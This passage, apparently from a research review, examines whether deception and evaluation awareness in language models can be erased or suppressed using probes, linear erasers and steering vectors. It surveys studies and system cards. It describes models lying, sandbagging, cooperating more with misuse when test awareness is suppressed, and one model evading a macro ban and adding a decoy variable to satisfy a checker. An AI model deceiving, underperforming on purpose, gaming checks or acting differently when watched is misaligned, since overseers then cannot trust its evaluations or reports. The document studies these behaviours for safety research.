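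Other proxies also transfer unevenly. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained probes on role-played deceit in Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes mainly on direct factual lies and tested them in Mistral Small 3.1 on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by openly available models. The last column shows the AUC of a probe trained on the same kind of deceit it is tested on.

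| Study | Tested on | AUC after transfer | AUC with matching training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars | Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Insider trading, written report | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
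| Moustafa and colleagues | Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The matching probes for Liars' Bench had an advantage, because they used activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the model had just deceived the user. Still, the high scores in the last column suggest that the activations usually contain information about deception and that the transferred probes use the wrong direction.

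Hopkins and colleagues found a similar gap with a different kind of detector, Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other types. Training on more varied lies didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies could barely detect sandbagging, except that one trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII text transferred well to models playing chess badly on purpose. The detectors seemed to have learned the surface features of each situation.

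A probe can transfer perfectly between topics by detecting the prompt format rather than deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, and they identified lies about science and history with an AUC of 1.0. But every lie came from the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe that detected only the template would have scored just as well. When Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, the average AUC was 0.821, which is better evidence that the probes detected something the lies had in common.

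### Why transfer is harder for an eraser

When two kinds of deception share only part of their direction, a detector trained on one can still work well on the other, but an eraser can't. Luikham compared instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B with spontaneous deception, where the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, and the best probe trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with 89% accuracy.

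The instructed and spontaneous deception directions, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. As in the example of biographies and cover letters, the share of the difference that an eraser leaves is the sine of the angle between the two directions. Projecting out the instructed direction would therefore leave 85% of the spontaneous difference for fabrication and 90% for omission. The whitening step in LEACE would change these figures somewhat, but erasing a direction that gives 89% accuracy could still leave most of the difference.

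The AUC of 0.13 in the table means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the denials. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct lie and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Alternatively, the probe may rate these denials as honest because they resemble ordinary refusals, which usually are. In either case, the direction contains information about these lies. The reversed sign matters for a detector, but projecting out the direction would remove that information regardless of sign.

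Combining the two types of lie could cause LEACE to miss information about deception, though. Suppose direct lies raise one coordinate by 1 compared with similar honest answers, and denials lower it by 1. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average difference between lies and honest answers is zero, so LEACE would leave this coordinate alone. Someone who knew which type of lie to look for could still use the coordinate to distinguish lies from honest answers perfectly.

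The remedy is to use TC-LEACE, the eraser that works within task classes, with the type of situation as the task label. It then compares direct lies only with honest answers to direct questions, and denials only with honest answers about dangerous knowledge, so it finds the coordinate in both cases.

To look for what different kinds of deceit have in common, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 principal components and asked a language model to describe each one and rate how well it would generalise. Selecting components by these ratings is another form of choosing features by inspection. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components raised the AUC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. They didn't remove the components from the running model, so the result concerns only detection.

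*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied INLP to models that had argued for right and wrong answers to exam questions. New probes did no better than chance only after about 20 directions had been removed from Qwen 3B and nearly 100 from two larger models. Boxo and colleagues take this as evidence that many directions encode deception, but INLP often removes more directions than necessary, so the count is a poor estimate of that number. They also doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception.

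### Detecting deception and causing it

In Luikham's study, steering vectors controlled deception best when they were computed at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. Yet probes could hardly predict spontaneous deception at that token, with an accuracy of 53%, compared with 93% on the tokens of the answer, where detection worked best.

If a linear probe is nearly at chance at some token, a linear eraser has almost nothing to remove there. The audit will then look good whether or not anyone runs the eraser, even though the model can still deceive.

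A direction can also track deception without being a usable control for it. In the small models that Nyoma studied, a probe trained on one model family detected deception in two others with an average AUC of 0.933. But adding the deception direction to an honest model's activations produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight trials, and subtracting it never turned a lie into the truth. Eight trials is a small sample.

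Feature labels are also an unreliable guide to what causes a model to deceive. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it gained by lying about its faction. The study took sparse autoencoder features with automatic labels related to deception and turned them down as far as the software allowed. None of these changes stopped the model from lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the features may respond to text about deception without helping to produce it.

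To look for causes of deception, *The Point of No Return* (2026) identifies the sentence in a model's written reasoning where it commits to deceiving. In one task, the model guides an explorer through a maze and may send them away from the shortest path. The task determines whether the advice was deceptive, so no judge has to read the answer. For each selected attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the researchers compute the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the commitment sentence. They add this difference back while the model writes and measure how often the model deceives.

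### Experiments that suppress lying

Luikham's steering experiments are the most direct comparison of instructed and spontaneous deception. The table shows the judge's average deception scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the scores after subtracting a vector computed from each kind of deception.

| Test prompts | Kind of deceit | No steering | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector |
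|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed to deceive | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed to deceive | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

The instructed vector worked almost as well as the spontaneous vector on spontaneous deceit, and better on fabrication. This is encouraging because instructed lies are much easier to collect. But the model rarely fabricated anything spontaneously, so Luikham also looked at only the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97% of these answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous vector and 35% for random vectors of the same size. Some of the improvement therefore comes from disturbing the model. Stronger steering made the text less coherent.

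Steering can also move activations further than erasure does. Suppose honest answers lie at −1 along the deception direction and deceptive ones at +1. A linear eraser moves both to the average, 0. Steering by subtracting 2 moves the deceptive answers to −1, where the honest ones were, and the honest ones to −3. So evidence that steering makes a model honest doesn't show that erasure would.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, came closer to removing deception. They chose questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. They searched for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying the most. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero lowered its rate of false answers to about what it was without the instruction to lie.

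These heads may not be specific to deception. Huan and colleagues found that the model reads words such as "lie" from the prompt at around layers 11 and 12, and that blocking this disrupts the lie. Removing the heads may therefore only stop the model from processing the instruction to lie, which would not prevent lies it tells without being instructed to.

Their steering vectors, made from pairs of prompts that asked for truth or lies, provide some evidence on this point. They raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model had been told to lie. They also made a simulated salesperson whose prompt only encouraged it to sell more honest. The salesperson generally sold less as it became more honest, but it sold more than one made equally honest by changing its prompt.

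The steering slightly lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 61.3% to 59.7%. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. Another possible explanation is that steering disrupts the model generally, since steering towards lying also lowered the score, to 57.1%.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, split a layer's computation into features that people can inspect. The researchers found 112 features linked to deception in Qwen 3 4B and suppressed the ten most common. The model then stopped deceiving on every test prompt where it had previously deceived. Amplifying the same features made 21% of the honest answers deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive answers honest.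 If the features simply controlled the amount of deception, amplifying them shouldn't have made deceptive answers honest.

### The parallel with harmfulness

Researchers who want to stop models from helping with harmful requests have a similar problem. They can label plainly harmful requests, but users disguise them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* calls an intervention faithful if it erases the harmful concept itself, so that it also works against unfamiliar jailbreaks. The paper shows that this is feasible without damaging harmless abilities when the concepts are arranged linearly, but not in the general nonlinear case.

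Lying provides a simple illustration of why nonlinear concepts are difficult. Let b be 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if it asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is lying when b and s differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the averages are

$$E[(b,s)\mid \text{lie}]=E[(b,s)\mid \text{honest}]=(0,0).$$

Linear guardedness already holds, so LEACE would change nothing, but an attacker who multiplies b (what the model believes) by s (what it is about to say) can identify every lie. According to the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, hiding the lies from all attackers requires destroying at least one of these two bits in the representation.

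A model needs both b and s to be honest, because honesty means making its statements match its beliefs. Complete erasure would therefore be harmful in this example. Erasure would be easier in the linear case, where the model would also have a separate feature for intending to mislead, because an eraser could remove that feature and leave b and s alone. Real models fall between these two cases, since linear probes detect many lies, but usually only of the kind they were trained on.

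The paper's remedy, COCA, changes the model to make the concept easier to erase. It rewrites the training data so that the model identifies any unsafe concept in a request and assesses whether it is harmful before responding. This simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless representations, and ordinary linear erasers work better afterwards. COCA significantly reduced the success of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, and the models remained good at mathematics and programming.

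The equivalent for deception would be to train a model to write down what it believes and what the user will conclude from its answer. This would be riskier than with harmfulness, because a model that deceives could also misreport its beliefs. A model has less reason to misdescribe the harmful intent in a jailbreak, since that intent belongs to the user.

### What would count as success

The right test depends on why someone wants to remove deception. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses the concept can sensibly aim to make it unreadable in the model's representations. A developer who wants an honest model should care more about the model's behavior. The model should deceive less often in situations that weren't used to fit the eraser, including spontaneous deceit and misleading omissions, and the drop should be larger than a random edit of similar size produces.

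An evaluation should check the model's beliefs before and after the edit, because erasing its knowledge of an answer would stop it from lying about that answer without making it honest. The prompted-lying tests in *Did you lie?* cover lies told under pressure, in role-play and on instruction, and include only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Repeating those questions under the neutral prompt after the edit would show whether the knowledge survived. Refusals and incoherent answers should be counted separately from honest ones.

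An eraser may also damage the ability to understand other people's mistakes. Huan and colleagues point out that reasoning about what others believe, known as theory of mind, is important for lying well. It is just as important for teaching, or for warning someone about a scam. General knowledge tests such as MMLU would probably miss this kind of damage, so the test needs cases like these:

| Situation | Someone has a false belief | The model is deceiving | Desired effect of the eraser |
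|---|---|---|---|
| It hides a crash from a car buyer | Yes | Yes | The deception stops |
| It corrects a customer who has the wrong price in mind | Yes | No | No change |
| It predicts where a character will look for keys that someone has moved | Yes | No | No change |
| It explains why a fraudulent email is convincing | Yes | No | No change |
| It answers a question about the weather | No | No | No change |

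Most training data for deception compares the first row with the last. These rows differ both in whether the model is deceiving and in whether anyone has a false belief, so a linear eraser would also remove some of the information about false beliefs. Taking the honest examples from the middle three rows avoids this, because someone is then mistaken in both the honest and the deceptive examples. An eraser fitted to those examples preserves information about false beliefs to the extent that the model represents them the same way whether or not it caused them.

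If the model represents false beliefs and its own intention to mislead along separate directions, removing deception needn't make it worse at understanding people. If it computes deception only by combining its own belief and goal with the listener's belief, there may be no separate direction to remove. Comparing performance on the middle three rows before and after the edit would help show which is true. If the model stops deceiving customers but can no longer predict where the character will look for the keys, the eraser has probably removed part of its theory of mind.

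## Removing awareness of being tested

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, including that it is a language model, which company trained it, and whether the current input comes from training, a test or a real user. Evaluation awareness is the part that concerns tests, and researchers try to suppress it more often than the rest. Several experiments have made models stop mentioning tests, but the models' activations and behaviour suggest that they often still recognise when they are being tested.

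Developers want to suppress a model's awareness of being tested because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. It might also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model talked too often about being tested. Developers usually apply the edit only during a test and release the unedited model.

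### What the labels record

Nobody can directly label what a model takes its situation to be, so researchers use substitutes:

| Proxy label | What it records | What else tends to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question or ordinary conversation | Where the prompt came from | Format, topic, length and style |
| A statement that the model is talking to an evaluator or to a real user | What the prompt asserts | Little, if the rest of the prompt is the same |
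| Invented or real names and web addresses | Whether the scenario looks artificial | Whether anyone could be harmed |
| "Yes" or "no" after the question "are you being evaluated?" | Which answer the researchers supplied | Agreement with the question |
| Reasoning that does or doesn't mention a test | What the model writes | Suspicion of the user and reasons to refuse |

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model about tests can itself make it suspect one. A model may also recognise a test only when asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore distinguish between a model's ability to tell tests from deployment and its propensity to do so.

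### How format can replace context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the first label in the table on Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. A second probe's training data also included tests in a conversational format and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

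| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe with both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it.

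An eraser fitted to the same labels would have the same problem. Suppose that in two whitened coordinates, benchmark format moves a representation by 3 along the first and a test context moves it by 1 along the second. Benchmark questions and user requests then differ by (3, 1). Projecting out that direction makes the two groups linearly inseparable, but it leaves 95% of the difference that context alone makes. It also removes about two-thirds of the format difference, which the model needs to answer multiple-choice questions.

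Using equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt would fix the problem in this example. TC-LEACE, with format as the task label, would work even with unequal numbers, because it compares tests only with requests in the same format.

But the second probe may not detect whether the model represents a prompt as a test. It flagged every opening line of a dialogue as a test, though these lines contain little sign of one. It may have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset, or the style of the language model that rewrote the requests. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests used in safety testing, but neither probe classified any of their prompts as tests.

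Probes trained on other labels classify safety tests very differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six sets of labels in Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe, based on "yes" and "no" answers, classified all the prompts in an insider-trading test as evaluations, along with 94% in a sandbagging test and 81% in a role-playing test, but only 37% in a fourth deception test. The models and prompts differed from Devbunova's, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that an eraser's effect on a safety test could depend heavily on which label it was fitted to.

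### Probes that survive rewriting

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. When they asked the models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, 24 models beat chance. The best AUC was 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best AUC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the transcripts fell to about chance.

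The models' activations were much more informative than their answers. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on prompts from SAD, a benchmark of situational awareness, and tested them on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts. The probes' AUC stayed at or above 0.98, even though the rewriting reduced Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%.

This is good evidence that the probes did not depend on exact wording or layout, but weaker evidence that they detected awareness of a test. The rewritten prompts kept their meaning, so a probe that had learned the typical topics of tests would also have worked on them. Ruling that out requires comparing tests with real requests on the same topics.

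### Which measures agree

Nayan and colleagues calculated 15 correlations between six measures, and only one was significant. If the measures all tracked one trait, models that scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. In the significant correlation, models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently, for example as hypothetical (ρ = −0.79). Model size did not explain this. How well a model recognised transcripts was not significantly correlated with how well it told tests from requests when format was controlled (ρ = −0.18), or with how well a probe could read that distinction (ρ = −0.11).

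Each comparison included only 32 to 36 models, so it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3. The results are still a reason not to substitute one measure for another.

Heidari and colleagues compared measures of test awareness prompt by prompt in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that said the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction distinguished real conversations from MASK questions with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. But its scores barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and random directions predicted this about as well.

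That comparison was unlikely to show a strong link. All the prompts came from MASK, so every one was a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers didn't mention testing. A mixture of tests and real conversations would have given both measures more room to vary.

### Adding a vector does not erase the distinction

Most suppression experiments use steering, which subtracts the same vector from every activation. Erasure instead removes the differences between activations along a direction. If u is a direction of length one, α is the strength of the steering and m is a fixed vector, the two edits are

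$$x_{\text{steer}}=x-\alpha u,\qquad x_{\text{erase}}=x-u\,u^{\top}(x-m).$$

Their effects on the covariance with the label Z are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{\text{steer}},Z)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,Z),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_{\text{erase}},Z)=(I-uu^{\top})\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,Z).$$

Steering leaves the covariance between the activations and the label unchanged, so a new linear probe at the edited layer would predict the label exactly as well as before. Projecting out u reduces this covariance to zero if u points along the difference between the class means.

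Steering can still change behaviour if it moves the representations of tests to where those of real conversations were before steering, as in the earlier example with deceptive and honest answers. Later layers may then process a test as they would normally process a real conversation.

If the goal is for a model to act as if it were deployed, m should be the average for real conversations, which gives every input the value that is normal in deployment. If m is instead the average over equal numbers of tests and real conversations, erasure puts every input halfway between the two, and the model may treat real requests with some suspicion. The guarantee of linear guardedness is the same for any m.

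Editing a single layer may also not be enough, because later layers can recompute from the rest of the prompt whether the model is being tested. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, steering one layer changed the AUC for recognising transcripts by at most 0.017, while steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered it by up to 0.123. The success rate of harmful requests shifted by 7.5 percentage points, down when they steered towards deployment and up when they steered towards evaluation. Steering with random vectors had none of these effects.

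### Suppression experiments on open models

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reverse deliberate underperformance, the hardest case for ordinary tests. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

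The model had been told to underperform, so it could do so without recognising a test. Nguyen and colleagues suspect it did not use the representations they edited. Sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so much of that effect may have come from disturbing the model.

One way to avoid this problem is to train a model whose behaviour depends on recognising a test. Devbunova reports that Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* and found a direction whose removal suppressed the test-specific behaviour. Such a model gives researchers a known answer to check against. But a distinction trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

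In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied models that had no such training. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one request used realistic names or web addresses and the other used obviously invented ones. A judge model marked passages where the reasoning mentioned being tested, and they trained a probe to distinguish these from passages that concerned only the task. They then edited the weights of the 800 neurons most closely aligned with the probe's direction, to make the neurons respond less to that direction.

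The table shows results before and after suppression. The last two columns come from separate tasks, such as forging a transcript for Stanford University or for "Test University".

| Model | Reasoning mentions a test | Completes harmful tasks, real names | Completes harmful tasks, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 17.7% → 0.8% | 36.2% → 28.8% | 69.7% → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9% → 6.2% | 20.1% → 41.8% | 37.5% → 68.0% |
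| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.7% → 0.9% | 12.0% → 9.4% | 20.8% → 15.4% |

Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that awareness of a possible test had made Qwen3 less likely to comply. Another explanation is that the labels also captured refusal. Qwen3 carried out the request in only 14.5% of the cases labelled as aware, compared with 46.1% of the others, the widest gap of the three models. In some labelled passages, the model reasons both that the user may be testing it and that it should refuse, so an edit fitted to them could weaken refusal directly. Fitting the edit only to refusals, contrasting those that mention testing with those that don't, would distinguish the two explanations.

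Heidari and colleagues mainly demonstrated that steering can make models talk more about being tested. Steering towards evaluation raised a judge's score for such talk by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B, but by only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering towards deployment did not consistently lower the score, because it was already close to zero. The experiment therefore could not show whether removing the steering direction would make models stop recognising tests.

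The measurements also show why an eraser fitted to a base model needs refitting after fine-tuning. In Olmo3-7B, the directions before and after the first round of fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.72, so projecting out the old direction would leave about 69% of the new difference. Later training stages barely changed the direction, so an eraser fitted after the first round should remain usable.

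### Suppression tests in system cards

Anthropic has included suppression tests in several system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Most of its vectors came from pairs of prompts, such as one saying the assistant is "undergoing testing" and one saying it is having a conversation. Its main measure was an automated audit, in which another model puts Claude in simulated situations and a grader scores Claude's behaviour.

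| Model | Effect of suppression on misaligned behaviour | Effect of control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Modest increase with most vectors | Similar but weaker |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Moderate increase with one vector of four | Much smaller |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Moderate increase with all three vectors | Smaller or not significant |

The controls matter most for Opus 4.5. Anthropic suppressed random sparse autoencoder features in that model and concluded that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from steering itself. It also judged the effect noticeably weaker than in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before training Opus 4.5, Anthropic had removed training scenarios that resembled its tests, but the model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

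For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four contrasts, and only the one between testing and conversation had a substantial effect. The contrast between "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario" had a much smaller effect, although both contrasts might seem reasonable labels for the same concept. With the vector from the testing and conversation contrast, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than an unedited Opus 4.5 but better than an unedited Sonnet 4.5.

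Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Suppression also left scores on two biology tasks unchanged, so it revealed no hidden ability on those tasks.

The results for Mythos Preview were similar. Anthropic found that cooperation with misuse increased most, while deception increased only slightly and never scored above 4 out of 10 in any conversation. The edited model still behaved better overall than the unedited Opus 4.6. Suppression reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more sharply in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, than in any earlier one, so the effect on deception may not stay small in future models.

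More misuse when awareness of being tested is suppressed could mean that the models behave well partly because they recognise tests. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suggests that checking for a test may be one way the model recognises misuse. The model would then make the same check in real use, and suppressing it would make the model look less safe than it is. Running the edited and unedited models on realistic misuse attempts, with no sign of a test, would help distinguish these explanations. If the unedited model refuses and the edited one complies, the edit has probably damaged the model's ability to recognise misuse.

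In a more recent card, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests can largely be distinguished from real use in its internal representations. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest. In some examples from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model behaved well while its activations suggested that it recognised a test. In others, it took a forbidden action because, or at least while, it seemed to regard the environment as fake. For the card's white-box analysis, Anthropic read the activations but did not suppress them.

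### Less talk about tests, or less knowledge of them

A model can stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.6 using its blackmail test, one of its less realistic scenarios. It applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each answer. An answer counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation.

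Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced the number of answers that the oracle flagged as aware of being tested, but that number remained fairly high. Some of the remaining flags may be false positives. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 2% of tokens, 64% of answers would be flagged even if the model never recognised a test. Running the same procedure on real conversations would show how common such errors are.

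For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a control of this kind with a similar tool. The tool detected signs of awareness in 7.6% of the turns in Anthropic's audits, and in most of those turns the model did not mention testing. In real coding sessions, it detected such hidden awareness in only about 0.3% of turns. The tool's results agreed only weakly with those of a probe fitted to prompts with and without phrases like "this is a test". At least one of the two must be a poor measure of awareness, so an edit that removes awareness as measured by the probe might not remove it as measured by the tool.

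A model can also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which talk of being tested had a limited effect on behaviour. If an edit leaves behaviour unchanged, there are at least three possible explanations: the model never used the knowledge, the edit failed to remove it, or the edit removed only the tendency to mention it.

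### What proxy-specific erasure would look like

Suppose someone erases the direction that separates "you are talking to an evaluator" from "you are talking to a real user". New probes can no longer tell these statements apart, and the model stops writing that it is being tested. But erasing this proxy has not removed the concept of being tested. The model still infers that the situation is artificial from other clues, such as a nonexistent company in the prompt or a password conveniently left in an open file, and behaves accordingly.

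Abdelnabi and Salem's results look somewhat like this. Before suppression, QwQ's completion rate on harmful tasks was 33.5 percentage points higher when the names were invented than when they were real. After suppression, QwQ hardly ever mentioned tests, but the gap was still 24.2 points. In Qwen3, the gap grew from 17.4 to 26.2 points. The models still responded to the difference between real and invented names, although this doesn't prove that they recognised a test. Forging a transcript harms fewer people if the university doesn't exist than if it does, so a model has a reason to treat the two requests differently in real use too.

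A better test would use clues that don't change who could be harmed, such as an unusually formal user or a tool for submitting answers. It could work as follows:

1. Write pairs of tasks that differ only in one such clue, and keep some kinds of clue out of the data used to fit the eraser.
2. Apply the eraser and train new attackers to predict from the activations whether the unfamiliar clues are present. Include layers after the last edit, where the model may have worked out the answer again.
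3. Compare the model's behaviour within each pair before and after the edit, and after an equally large random edit.
4. Repeat the comparison with real requests to check that the model still refuses misuse and can still answer multiple-choice questions.

The second step can produce a false alarm, because a model may represent a user as formal without inferring anything about a test, so the third step is more informative. If behaviour differed within the pairs before the edit and no longer does, the model has stopped acting on the clue. If the difference disappears for familiar clues but remains for unfamiliar ones, the eraser removed only the form of the concept that its labels captured. If behaviour never differed, the pairs can't show whether the eraser works, and it is better to test the eraser on a model trained to behave differently in tests.

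### What remains of situational awareness

These labels cover a small part of situational awareness. A model that no longer distinguishes tests from deployment may still encode that it is an AI, who developed it, how developers train such models, and that someone may read its output. It could use any of these facts to behave differently when it predicts oversight. The vectors for Mythos Preview covered slightly more, because one contrasted monitored and unmonitored output, and another contrasted agents that do and don't behave differently when observed.

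An eraser fitted to "this is a test" and "this is a real user" may not remove a model's knowledge of graders, since a grader can score training exercises and real work as well as tests. During training, Mythos Preview once used macros after being told not to, then added an unused variable to declare that it had used none. Its activations suggested that it was trying to satisfy an automatic checker, although its text never mentioned one.

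Removing all of situational awareness would do more harm than good in most applications. A model needs it to answer honestly when someone asks whether it is an AI, and to distinguish commands that will run on a live server from those that will run on a test server. Someone who wants to suppress evaluation awareness should include such cases, along with requests for help with software tests, among the examples where the model's behaviour must stay the same.
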